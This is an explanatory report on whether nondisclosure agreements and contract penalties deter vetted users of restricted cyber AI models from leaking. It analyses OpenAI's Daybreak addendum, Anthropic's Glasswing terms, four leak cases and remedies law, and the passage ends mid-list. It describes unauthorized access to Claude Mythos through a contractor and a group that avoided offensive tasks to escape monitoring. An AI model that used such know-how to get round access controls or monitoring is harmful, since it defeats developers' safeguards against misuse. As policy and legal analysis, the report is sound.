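# Do nondisclosure agreements and contractual penalties stop vetted AI users from leaking?

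## What do vetted AI users agree to, and how is a penalty meant to stop a leak?

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids passing on specified information. Companies commonly sign one before a merger or a joint research project. AI developers now use NDAs, or put equivalent terms into longer contracts, when they let an organization use a model before the public can, or with fewer restrictions. A vetted user is an organization that the developer has approved after checking who it is and what it wants the model for. It gets restricted access, which is the use of a model, or of abilities within a model, that the developer keeps closed to everyone else.

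If a vetted user leaks, the developer can end its access and try to claim money. The money would compensate the developer, and the prospect of having to pay is meant to make people careful. Whether this works depends on what the contract entitles the developer to and how likely the developer is to collect.

### Why developers hold some models back

The clearest cases of vetted access come from cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw in a browser and write a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in) is as useful to attackers as to the browser's maintainers. Developers mostly handle this by training models to refuse and by filtering requests, which also blocks a lot of honest security work. The alternative is to vet users and relax the refusals for those who pass.

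OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) illustrates how much relaxing a model's restrictions changes its responses. In an internal test built from requests for things like exploit chains and authentication bypasses, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only vetted users can reach, completed 95.0%. The test measures how readily a model complies more than how skilled it is. On one of OpenAI's harder exploit-writing evaluations, the general model, with its outer safeguards off, did best in the standard setting. But an outsider would mostly be looking for a model that complies.

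Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives organizations that maintain important software the use of a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organizations. In June the company added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not release the model generally because doing so would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. The contracts therefore only need to protect a head start of some months, and a leak early in that period does more harm than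 one near the end.

OpenAI launched its program as Trusted Access for Cyber and now calls it Daybreak. It has had two tiers since August 2026. OpenAI directs most defenders to Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Red offers the specialized cyber models and requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The newest of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), a blog post based on the company's announcement, reports that the model went first to a select group of Red customers and that OpenAI rates its hacking ability "Critical" on the company's own risk scale, up from "High" for its predecessor.

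OpenAI's August announcement gives no membership figure, but two other figures give a rough idea of scale. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported partnerships with 16 large security vendors, and OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidized access in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Both individuals and organizations can join.

### Access, output and program facts

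"Leak" covers three different events here, and the contracts treat them differently.

Someone can leak the access itself. An employee can give an outsider a login or an API key (a string of characters that software uses to identify a paying customer), a thief can steal one, or the employee can keep the password and enter the outsider's requests. The developer can end this kind of leak by disabling the credentials once it learns of the leak. Access to Mythos leaked in April 2026, in the first month of Glasswing.

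A user can leak what the model produced. The worst case is a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in widely used software. Switching off the user's account doesn't contain such a leak, because the recipient can use the exploit without the model.

Someone can also leak facts about the program, such as who belongs to it, what the unreleased model can do, and what the terms are. This usually does less harm to outsiders, and the public interest in knowing may be considerable. People also associate NDAs most with this kind of information.

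### OpenAI's addendum, clause by clause

OpenAI publishes its terms for vetted users on the application form, as a "participant addendum" to the customer's ordinary services agreement. On August 9, 2026, the addendum had six main clauses.

Under clause 1, the applicant gives a legally binding assurance that its answers on the form are true, and it must report material changes. A false answer is a material breach of the whole agreement, so if a company lied to get access, OpenAI can act without proving that anything leaked.

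Under clauses 2 and 3, the customer may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorized security work, and only through its own personnel. The clauses list forms of "cyber abuse", including credential theft, denial-of-service attacks and assistance to "identified malicious cyber actors". Vulnerability analysis and responsible disclosure are still permitted, provided they do not enable real-world harm or give "actionable assistance for abuse".

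Clause 4 addresses leaks of access. It covers the approved credentials: the organization's ID, its API keys and the IDs of particular approved users. The customer may give access only to staff who need it and is "responsible for all activities" on those credentials, with no exception for theft or a disobedient employee. The customer may not pass the credentials to third parties, and may not "share or sell access to the capabilities" without OpenAI's written consent, which probably also bars an employee from entering a friend's requests. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, specifically rules out resale, proxying and any use in products that face outside customers.

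OpenAI gives some users that consent. A partner program launched in June lets security vendors use the model in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The ban on sharing is therefore a default, and more people benefit from the restricted abilities than OpenAI has vetted.

Clause 4 also requires customers to notify OpenAI immediately if they know of or reasonably suspect unauthorized use. This is sensible, since OpenAI can revoke a stolen key only after it learns of the theft, but the notice also gives OpenAI its first evidence against the customer.

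Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it thinks necessary "in its sole discretion". Its examples include suspending or ending access without a refund, demanding more documents, and pursuing every remedy the law allows. OpenAI can therefore remove a user from the program, or exclude them, without going to court.

Clause 6 contains an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses or claims that fall on the other party. The customer must cover liabilities, damages and costs "payable to a third party" that arise from use of the credentials in violation of the addendum. For example, if an outsider uses a leaked key to break into a hospital, the hospital sues OpenAI, and OpenAI settles, the customer owes OpenAI the settlement and reasonable legal fees. If the outsider only explores the model for a week and then describes it to a competitor, OpenAI may have lost something valuable, but the indemnity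 doesn't cover that loss because OpenAI owes nothing to a third party. OpenAI would have to sue for breach of contract and prove its own loss. The clause exempts government entities that the law prohibits from giving such a promise.

Business contracts usually cap what one party can owe the other, and OpenAI's services agreement includes such a liability cap. The last sentence of clause 6 removes the customer's cap for the addendum, so the contract sets no limit on what a customer that shares access might owe.

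The addendum doesn't set a sum owed for a breach. A contract can set one through liquidated damages, an amount the parties agree on in advance so that the injured party doesn't have to prove what it lost. (If the amount is far above the interest it protects, some courts call it a penalty clause and refuse to enforce it.) So OpenAI's vetted users face no contractual penalty in the strict sense. They face a claim of unlimited and unknown size, which is harder for OpenAI to win and for anyone else to picture.

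### The services agreement underneath

The addendum has no confidentiality clause. The confidentiality terms are in the general services agreement, which OpenAI offers to all business customers. In the May 2025 version, each side must protect information that the other marks as confidential or that a reasonable recipient would understand is confidential. It may share the information only with people who need it and who have accepted equally strict duties, and it is responsible for breaches by its employees and contractors. Information stops counting as confidential once it becomes public through no fault of the recipient, so after one customer leaks a fact, the others are largely free to repeat it. A separate clause forbids either side from making public statements about the relationship without written permission.

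These terms suit facts about the program well enough but suit model output badly, because the customer owns its output and the agreement treats inputs and outputs as confidential mainly, it seems, to protect the customer. A customer that publishes an exploit the model wrote is therefore publishing its own property. OpenAI's better argument would be that premature publication gives "actionable assistance for abuse" under clause 3 of the addendum. If the victim of an attack then sued OpenAI, a second indemnity in the services agreement would help OpenAI, because it also requires the customer to cover third-party lawsuits related to the customer's content.

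The liability caps also differ. The general agreement limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI over the preceding twelve months, which could be almost nothing for a defender working on free credits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, gross negligence or willful misconduct, but it does cover an ordinary careless breach of confidentiality. The addendum lifts the cap only for its own duties.

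| What leaks | Main term against it | Does an indemnity apply? | Ceiling on other damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ban on sharing (addendum) | Yes, for sums payable to third parties | None |
| Model output | Ban on cyber abuse (addendum), if publication amounts to that | Yes, for third-party lawsuits over the content | None, if the addendum applies |
| Facts about the program | Confidentiality and publicity (services agreement) | Rarely, since few third parties would have a claim | Twelve months' payments, unless the breach was willful or grossly negligent |

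The May 2025 agreement oddly omits confidentiality and publicity from its list of provisions that survive termination. OpenAI can still pursue a breach that happened during the contract. Its position looks weaker against a former customer that first discloses information after the contract ends, though OpenAI could argue that the duty continues because of trade secret law or the nature of the promise.

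All of this wording can change. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI revised the services agreement effective January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) shows that the exclusion of indirect damages was unchanged in August. By late November, OpenAI had retitled the application form for the addendum as *Request Daybreak Access*, though the page announcing GPT-6 Cyber links to the same address as before. It is unclear whether the addendum's clauses changed too, so the August text is best read as the wording at that date. Large customers may also have signed their own enterprise agreements, and customers who reach the models through Amazon's cloud have a different base agreement.

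### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Glasswing members signed a separate NDA, which Anthropic later revised. Of Anthropic's standard published contracts, the closest to that NDA is the *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, for businesses that promote Claude or build services around it. The agreement gives no right to use any model, so it is mainly useful as evidence of how Anthropic drafts confidentiality terms.

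Anthropic's agreement is stricter than OpenAI's general agreement about keeping facts about the program secret. Confidential information includes even the existence of discussions between the parties, and the partner needs consent to make any public statement about taking part. Both restrictions survive termination. The partner must also report a confirmed security incident affecting Anthropic's information within 72 hours. Each side's liability is capped at $50,000, except for indemnities, fraud or willful misconduct, and a breach of confidentiality by the partner. A breach of confidentiality by Anthropic stays capped unless one of the other exceptions applies. Anthropic can inspect a partner's records for a year after the contract ends, which might help it investigate a leak. As in OpenAI's addendum, the indemnity covers claims by third parties, and there are no liquidated damages.

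### The expected sanction

Suppose the contract would support an award of $1 million. A person or company thinking about leaking has reason to discount that figure, because several things must happen before anyone pays. The developer has to establish who leaked, to the standard that the sanction requires (this is attribution). It has to decide to bring a claim. It has to win. The expected sanction is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that all of this happens:

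expected sanction = P(attributed) × P(sued, if attributed) × P(won, if sued) × amount recovered

Suppose a leak has a 0.3 chance of being attributed, a 0.2 chance of then leading to a suit, and a 0.7 chance of the developer winning that suit, with $1,000,000 at stake. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $42,000, about 96% less than the full amount, even though none of the three probabilities is absurdly low. These numbers are invented to illustrate the multiplication, and nobody has measured them for AI access programs. At these odds, deterring a leaker who cares only about the average outcome would take an award of roughly $24 for every dollar the leaker stands to gain.

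The real probabilities surely differ by kind of leak. Leaks of access should be the easiest to attribute, because OpenAI ties credentials to named users, verifies identities and monitors accounts. A fact passed to a journalist by phone leaves no trace in those systems. Attribution has gaps even for access. Both Daybreak tiers are available through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, where Amazon (2026) promises that "no one can access customer prompts or outputs". This is good for privacy, but it means the customer may hold much of the evidence of misuse.

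The chance of a suit is probably the least certain number. OpenAI's agreement sends most money claims to private arbitration after up to sixty days of informal talks, so "suit" here includes arbitration. In court or in arbitration, the developer would be acting against its own customer. Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic sells access to the model through their clouds. Anthropic seems very unlikely to sue one of them over a careless engineer.

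Exclusion takes fewer steps than a lawsuit, because clause 5 lets OpenAI act once its own suspicion is strong enough to satisfy it, without an arbitrator or proof of loss. If access is worth $200,000 to a company (also an invented figure) and the chance of attribution is again 0.3, the expected cost of losing access is $60,000, which is more than the expected cost of the million-dollar lawsuit. The lawsuit has the higher expected cost if the company can switch to another developer's model at little cost.

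The formula also assumes that somebody is deciding whether to leak. When a key is stolen, nobody inside the organization makes that decision, so the threat of liability can work only by making the organization take precautions beforehand. The $42,000 must then also be multiplied by the chance that a leak happens at all. If that chance is 10% a year, the result is $4,200 a year, and a company considering only this liability would not spend $10,000 a year on prevention. It might well do so for other reasons, such as keeping its access or its reputation. Any penalty also falls on the organization that accepted the addendum, whereas the decision to leak may be made by an employee who never signed anything with OpenAI.

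## What has happened when restricted AI access leaked?

At least two of the four best-known leaks of restricted AI models came through someone who worked for another company that had its own deal with the developer. The four cases are Meta's LLaMA in 2023, a Mistral model in January 2024, OpenAI's Sora in November 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview, the Glasswing model, in April 2026. No lawsuit against the leaker is publicly known in any of them.

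LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked as weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and good enough hardware can run the model without the developer. With Sora and Mythos, outsiders gained access to models running on somebody else's computers, so the developer could still cut them off.

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry labs could apply for the weights through a form, and Meta approved applicants case by case. Those it approved accepted a non-transferable license for non-commercial research. This arrangement was looser than an NDA, since Meta had described the model in a public paper, but the form and the license were meant to keep the weights among approved users.

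Meta's restriction on access to LLaMA lasted a week. On March 3, an anonymous user on the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the model's weights, which let people download the files from one another. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. By then Meta had no practical way to get the weights back.

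Meta has never publicly named the leaker. It said at the time that some people had tried to get around its approval process, so the leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who lied on the form. The license would have been a weak deterrent to someone who applied under a false identity, because they wouldn't expect to be held to their signature.

Meta tried to remove copies by sending copyright takedown notices to GitHub and to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Unlike a license, copyright can bind people who never agreed to anything, but whether it protects model weights at all is unsettled. The notices removed some pages, but the torrent continued to circulate.

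In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights most businesses could download and use commercially. Suing a researcher that summer for leaking the older model would have been odd.

### Mistral, January 2024

On January 28, 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model to Hugging Face without explanation. Users found it surprisingly good and began to suspect it came from Mistral, a French AI company. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early-access customers had leaked the model.

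Mistral has not published the terms that customer agreed to. Mensch said the company built the model quickly, on top of Llama 2, to start working with a few selected customers. He also said the main training finished on the day Mistral released its Mistral 7B model. That was in late September 2023, so the customer had the model for at most four months before the leak. The leaked file was a compressed copy, slightly less accurate than the original.

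Of the four leaks, this one was traced most clearly to its source. Within three days Mistral said publicly that a customer's employee had leaked the model. Mensch said the file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognize its own model. He didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, which would have shown whose copy leaked, or all the copies shared one, which would have shown only that the model was Mistral's.

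No sanction became public. Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and the files stayed up. His only public request, posted on the upload page, was that the uploader "might consider attribution", meaning credit to Mistral. He also called the model old and said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", which would have weakened any lawsuit over confidential information.

Mistral had little reason to be angry. The model was no longer its best, the company was about to launch a better one, and the leak got many people talking about how good its models were. The chance of tracing the leak turned out to be high, but the chance of a lawsuit was close to zero, and so was the expected penalty. The customer may have punished its employee severely, or Mistral may have quietly dropped the customer. But an employee at another early-access company who wondered what would happen if they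 leaked a model would have learned only that Mistral's chief executive had joked about this leak.

### Sora, November 2024

OpenAI first showed Sora, which generates video from written descriptions, in February 2024. Before releasing it, the company gave access to safety testers and several hundred artists. According to OpenAI, participation was voluntary, and the artists' only obligations were to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details during development. The artists who later protested said that OpenAI also had to approve every video before they could share it.

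On November 26, a group of them put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone generate videos using the group's access. In an accompanying open letter, the group accused OpenAI of "art washing", meaning it used artists' names and unpaid testing to improve the image of a company worth about $150 billion. The group added that it did not oppose AI as a tool for art.

The page worked for about three hours. OpenAI then suspended early access for all the artists, including the hundreds who took no part in the protest. The videos that strangers had made in those hours remained online, but nobody outside OpenAI could make more, and the model's weights had never left the company. On December 9, less than two weeks later, OpenAI released Sora to paying customers in the United States and many other countries.

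OpenAI could easily attribute the leak because some of the artists had signed the letter with their own names. The suspension was the only sanction that became public. Claiming damages would have looked very bad for OpenAI, and the company's losses from three hours of video generation would have been hard to calculate.

An NDA is weak against people like these, who wanted the breach to be public and were willing to be blamed for it. Losing access probably doesn't much frighten someone who has just published a letter denouncing the program. The collective suspension could still have deterred other testers who valued their access, or led them to pressure colleagues who were planning a similar leak. But it also punished people who had kept their word, and a developer that does this often will find it harder to recruit testers.

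### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Of the four leaks, the Mythos leak most closely resembles current programs because it involved a model held back for its hacking ability. A small group in a private online forum gained access on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story two weeks later. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the forum as a channel on the chat service Discord whose members collected information about unreleased AI models.

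About fifty organizations had legitimate access to Mythos at that point. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of employees across those organizations could probably use the model and that a leak "was bound to happen".

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the access ran through a contractor's environment and that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not a Glasswing partner, so the NDA that Glasswing members signed would not have applied to it. A company that tests unreleased models has almost certainly accepted separate confidentiality terms, and its staff probably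 have too, but none of those documents is public. The other people in the forum had presumably signed nothing.

The group gained use of the model, but nobody reported a leak of the weights. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. There is much less evidence about what the group did with it. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) relayed members' statement that they were "building simple websites". Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) passed on that they had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Both statements come from the group or someone close to it, as does the claim that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

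The Mythos group had had access for two weeks when Bloomberg published on April 21, and still had it. The Sora leak lasted three hours. The difference probably has little to do with the contracts. The Sora protesters announced what they were doing, so OpenAI knew at once which access to switch off, while the Mythos group kept quiet. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the leak from journalists. Two weeks is a small part of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected its lead to last, but these were the first two weeks, when the partners had barely started patching.

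Anthropic added that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of access beyond the vendor, which it did not name. A day after Bloomberg's report, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) said that the investigation was still open and that it was unclear which contractor was involved. The Next Web described the forum member as still employed by the contractor. None of this coverage reported a dismissal, a lawsuit or a penalty for the vendor. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, though it may well have imposed a sanction privately. Finding the person should have been fairly easy, since the contractor knows its own staff and presumably has records of who used what.

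Anthropic also had reasons to avoid a public dispute. It was already suing the US Defense Department for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, and The Next Web pointed out that its case rested partly on how rigorously it controls access to its best models. Suing the vendor would have publicized the failure of those controls. The contractor was also not responsible for every leak. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled that the public first heard of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database, a mistake that no NDA with a partner could have prevented.

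### Fear of reprisal

Bloomberg's source on Mythos asked for anonymity "for fear of reprisal", but this doesn't prove that people feel the threat behind an NDA and leak anyway. The report doesn't specify who might retaliate. It could be Anthropic with a lawsuit, an employer, a prosecutor, or other members of the forum who were annoyed that someone had talked. The report calls the source only "a person familiar with the matter", so the source may never have used the model. The fear was also about talking to a reporter, which is a separate decision from using the model.

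SiliconANGLE reported that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If that is right, its members took the risk of getting caught seriously, but they responded by being careful rather than by giving up the model.

Someone who fears a large award can decide not to leak, or can leak in a way that is harder to trace, which lowers the expected sanction. In the earlier invented example, a $1 million claim had an expected sanction of $42,000. If the leaker's precautions lower the chance of attribution from 0.3 to 0.05, the expected sanction drops to $7,000. Doubling the award to $2 million would raise it only to $14,000, and would give the leaker more reason to take precautions. A large penalty can also give an organization a motive to hide a leak. If a contractor discovers that an employee has given friends access, and would owe a great deal if the developer found out, it has a motive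 to fix the problem without reporting it.

Fear of being noticed, which the group reportedly felt, may still have limited the harm. The group says it didn't use Mythos to break into anything. If so, monitoring probably did more to restrain it than any clause about damages. But this is weak protection, because another group might hide better or care less about being caught, and few intruders would have a milder motive than curiosity about a new model.

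### Leaks and penalties that nobody sees

Four leaks and no known lawsuits are not enough to conclude that NDAs don't work, because this list includes only cases in which somebody leaked. An employee who thought about sharing a login but decided against it because of the contract has left no record. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many people had access and how many of them would have leaked without the agreement, and no developer has published such data.

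With thousands of users, as in Lindner's remark, an NDA can prevent most leaks and still leave a substantial chance of at least one. Suppose that 3,000 people have access to a model and that, without an NDA, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it during the program. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an NDA makes each person ten times less likely to leak, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, which friends in a group chat do not.) An agreement that prevented nine out of ten leaks would be a success by most standards, but roughly one program in four would still leak. Newspapers would report those leaks, but not the programs where nothing leaked.

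By the same arithmetic, a leak becomes more likely as more people get access. Glasswing has grown from about 50 organizations to about 200 since the Mythos leak. If the number of people with access rose in proportion, to 12,000, the chance of at least one leak under the agreement would rise from 26% to about 70%, even if each person were as trustworthy as before.

Some leaks also stay hidden. The Mythos group was discovered because somebody talked to Bloomberg, and a group that wanted the model to commit crimes would not have offered a reporter a demonstration. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had as well. This was a guess, and he offered no evidence, but nothing in the public record could rule it out. The list of known leaks therefore leaves out both the contracts' successes and some of their worst failures.

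Sanctions are also hard to count, because they often stay private. Companies that settle a dispute commonly agree to keep the terms secret, and OpenAI's services agreement sends most money claims to private arbitration. Employers seldom announce why they fired someone. If one of the organizations that joined Glasswing in June had leaked in July, paid Anthropic and left the program, outsiders might never have heard about it, so a lack of reported sanctions doesn't mean there were none.

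Secrecy also works against the developer. A confidential settlement can compensate it for a leak and deter the company that pays, but it can't deter people who don't know about it. They judge their chances by the cases they have heard of, and from those a potential leaker in 2026 would reasonably conclude that developers cut off access and send takedown notices but don't sue.

| Case | What got out, and how fast | Who leaked | Reported sanction | What the case can show | What it cannot show |
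|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, one week after the announcement | Unknown | None against the leaker; takedown notices against copies | Nobody can recall weights, and the license did not stop this leaker | How many other recipients kept to the license because they had accepted it |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights, at most four months after training | An unnamed employee of an unnamed customer | None | A developer can trace a leak and choose not to punish it publicly | Whether the employee lost a job or the customer paid or lost access |
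| Sora, November 2024 | Use of the model, for about three hours | A group of artists, some of them named | Suspension of all the artists' early access | A developer can end a public leak of access quickly; protesters may accept blame | Whether the terms held back other unhappy testers |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Use of the model from launch day, for at least two weeks | A small forum group, reportedly with help from a contractor's employee | None | A secret leak can outlast a public one, and can come through a supplier | Whether Anthropic or the vendor acted privately, and whether other groups got in |

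## What can a developer win in court after a leak?

A developer that sued a vetted user over a leaked exploit could probably recover what it spent on the investigation, and perhaps some lost business. That may be a small fraction of the damage, because most victims of an exploit aren't parties to the contract, and contract law compensates the party that received the promise. A judge also can't make published information secret again. A contract can set the sum owed for a leak in advance, which avoids the argument over what the developer lost, but courts refuse to enforce sums they consider excessive.

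To see where a claim could fail, suppose that a small security firm in California has access to one of OpenAI's restricted cyber models. An engineer there uses the model to find a flaw in a popular file-transfer program and to write a working exploit. Before the program's maintainer has a patch, the engineer posts the exploit on a public forum under a pseudonym. Over the next three days, criminals use it to break into several hospitals, which lose $5 million in total. OpenAI spends $150,000 on investigators and lawyers. (The case is hypothetical, and so are its figures.)

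### From the forum post to an award

OpenAI first needs a contractual promise that covers the exploit. Its confidentiality clause is a poor fit for model output, so it would have to rely on the ban on cyber abuse in its addendum for vetted users. Anthropic would have the same difficulty with a confidentiality claim under its standard contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, which makes output the customer's own confidential information. Glasswing members, however, signed a separate agreement.

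The developer must next prove breach. A working exploit for an unpatched flaw is clearly "actionable assistance for abuse", which OpenAI's addendum forbids. A general description of the flaw would be a harder case, especially if the maintainer had ignored the firm's warnings for six months. If other rules of interpretation leave the wording in doubt, section 1654 of the California Civil Code requires it to be read against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's standard terms avoid this rule by treating neither side as the drafter. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has no such clause.

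Under the civil standard, OpenAI must then show only that the exploit more likely than not came from this firm. Its logs might show the firm's account generating the same code a day earlier. But anyone could have found the flaw, and OpenAI warns in its services agreement that other users may receive similar output, so the firm could argue that another customer found it with the same model. That would be hard to believe if the posted code matched the logged code, including its comments and variable names. OpenAI might not need to identify the engineer, since the firm is responsible for all activity on its credentials, although a post on an outside forum is arguably not such activity.

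Causation is easy to prove for the $150,000 spent on investigators, because OpenAI would not have hired them if nobody had posted the exploit. It is much harder to prove for lost business. A bank that cancels its OpenAI contract that month may be reacting to the leak, the price, or a competitor's new model. For the hospitals, someone would have to show that the attackers used the posted exploit rather than finding the flaw themselves.

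The last steps are proving the loss and getting a remedy for it. A claim can be doubtful overall even if each step is likely to succeed. If OpenAI had an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, given success on the earlier ones, it would have a 41% chance of succeeding at all four.

### The hospitals' $5 million

Section 3300 of the California Civil Code measures contract damages by the injured party's own loss, and section 3301 excludes damages that are not "clearly ascertainable in both their nature and origin". If OpenAI sues, its claim therefore starts at its own loss of $150,000, about 3% of what the hospitals lost.

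The hospitals can't sue under OpenAI's services agreement, because it gives third parties no right to do so. They could sue the firm for negligence, but they would have to persuade a court that the firm owed them a duty of care, and the firm would argue that criminals caused the damage. OpenAI can include the hospitals' $5 million in its claim only if they pursue OpenAI and it has to pay them, which would trigger the indemnity.

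The leak might also make governments trust OpenAI less with dangerous models, or let attackers learn what its newest model can do. But nobody sells that trust or secrecy separately, so OpenAI has no market price to give an arbitrator. California doesn't allow punitive damages for breach of contract, so OpenAI couldn't recover more by showing that the engineer behaved outrageously.

The contract may reduce the award further. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and goodwill, and limit other damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. These limits apply to breaches of confidentiality, though not to indemnities. If the firm had paid $60,000 in that period, Anthropic could recover at most $60,000 for its own losses, even if the leak had cost Anthropic $150,000. OpenAI's addendum lifts the limits, so OpenAI could at least ask for lost profits. Section 1668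 of California's Civil Code stops a company from using a cap to escape liability for willful injury, but the California Supreme Court explained in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that parties may still limit damages for a pure breach of contract.

### Why an injunction usually comes too late

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. If OpenAI learned on Thursday that the engineer planned to post the exploit on Friday, an injunction could prevent all of the harm. On Monday, a court could still order the firm to delete the post and hand over its copies, but hundreds of strangers might already have downloaded the exploit. A federal injunction binds only the parties, their agents and people who knowingly act together with them, so it wouldn't cover strangers who had simply found the exploit on a forum.

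Even before publication, a developer has no automatic right to an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court rejected a rule under which patent owners who proved infringement almost always got one. The owner must now show that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that money would be an inadequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest (Samuelson 2022, *Withholding Injunctions in Copyright Cases*). Federal courts have applied this test well beyond patent cases.

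A developer trying to stop a leak would usually need a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. Courts apply similar tests for preliminary and permanent injunctions, and Jarosz, in an article on patent cases, notes that both rely heavily on irreparable harm. A temporary restraining order is faster, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, called it "an extraordinary and drastic remedy".

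Many NDAs include a clause meant to settle in advance whether a leak causes irreparable harm. In OpenAI's services agreement, the recipient of confidential information acknowledges that damages alone would not make up for a leak, and the other side may "seek" an injunction or similar relief. The acknowledgment is the useful part, because anyone can seek an injunction without permission. But it helps OpenAI only when the leaked information is OpenAI's own, and if an exploit counts as the customer's confidential information, the clause protects the customer.

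The effect of a clause stipulating irreparable harm depends on the court. Among well-known forums, Delaware is the most favorable to these clauses. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), Martin Marietta, a producer of building materials, had received confidential information from Vulcan, another producer, under an NDA during friendly merger talks and then used it in a hostile takeover bid. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the bid for four months, and accepted that such a clause can be enough to establish irreparable harm.

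Delaware judges still look at the facts when a contract stipulates irreparable harm. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *AM General Holdings LLC v. The Renco Group, Inc.* (2016), an investor asked for immediate access to a joint venture's books and argued that the contract had already settled whether the harm was irreparable. The judge refused, explaining that such a stipulation lowers the burden of proof and decides a close case, but the parties can't take away the court's discretion.

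Federal courts generally give these clauses less weight than Delaware courts do. Mondaq's *Contracting for Irreparable Harm May Not Be as Effective as You Think* describes this difference as underappreciated. In *Dominion Video v. EchoStar* (2004), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to treat a stipulation as sufficient by itself. The later eBay decision further weakened the argument for giving stipulations automatic effect. If a court can't presume irreparable harm when someone infringes a patent, it has little reason to presume it because two companies agreed to it in a contract. OpenAI's agreement sends most customers' court cases to San Francisco, so Delaware's more generous approach wouldn't directly help OpenAI.

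A narrower clause might persuade more judges. Adams Drafting's *My Version of an “Irreparable Harm” Provision*, a blog post on contract language, calls it "nonsense" to claim that any breach of a contract would cause irreparable harm, and recommends naming the obligations for which the claim is plausible. For an AI access program, these would include keeping credentials and unpatched exploits private, but probably not the ban on users announcing that they have joined.

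Anthropic's standard terms let both sides seek an injunction in court despite their agreement to arbitrate. OpenAI's exception is narrower. It covers orders to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the service, or infringement of intellectual property, but doesn't mention the disclosure of secrets. California courts can issue provisional orders in support of an arbitration, so OpenAI would probably still get a hearing. But if the engineer is about to post the exploit, even a day spent arguing over which tribunal should hear the request could be too long.

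Injunctions work best against slow misuse. Martin Marietta needed months to carry out its takeover, so a four-month ban took away much of what it had gained from the breach. A vetted user building a product from OpenAI's confidential documents would be in a similar position. Posting an exploit, however, takes only seconds. The harm may then be irreparable in the ordinary sense, but an injunction requires harm that a court can still prevent.

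### When courts enforce a fixed sum

Suppose instead that the contract had required the firm to pay OpenAI $1 million for each leak. OpenAI would still have to prove the duty, the breach and the source of the leak, but not the amount it lost. The firm's best defense would be that the clause is a penalty.

The classic English case is *Dunlop v. New Garage* (1915). A garage that bought Dunlop's tires agreed not to resell them below list price, and to pay £5 for every tire, cover or tube it sold in breach of the agreement. The House of Lords, then the highest court, enforced the clause. One of the judges, Lord Dunedin, offered four considerations that might help in such cases:

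- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could conceivably follow from the breach.
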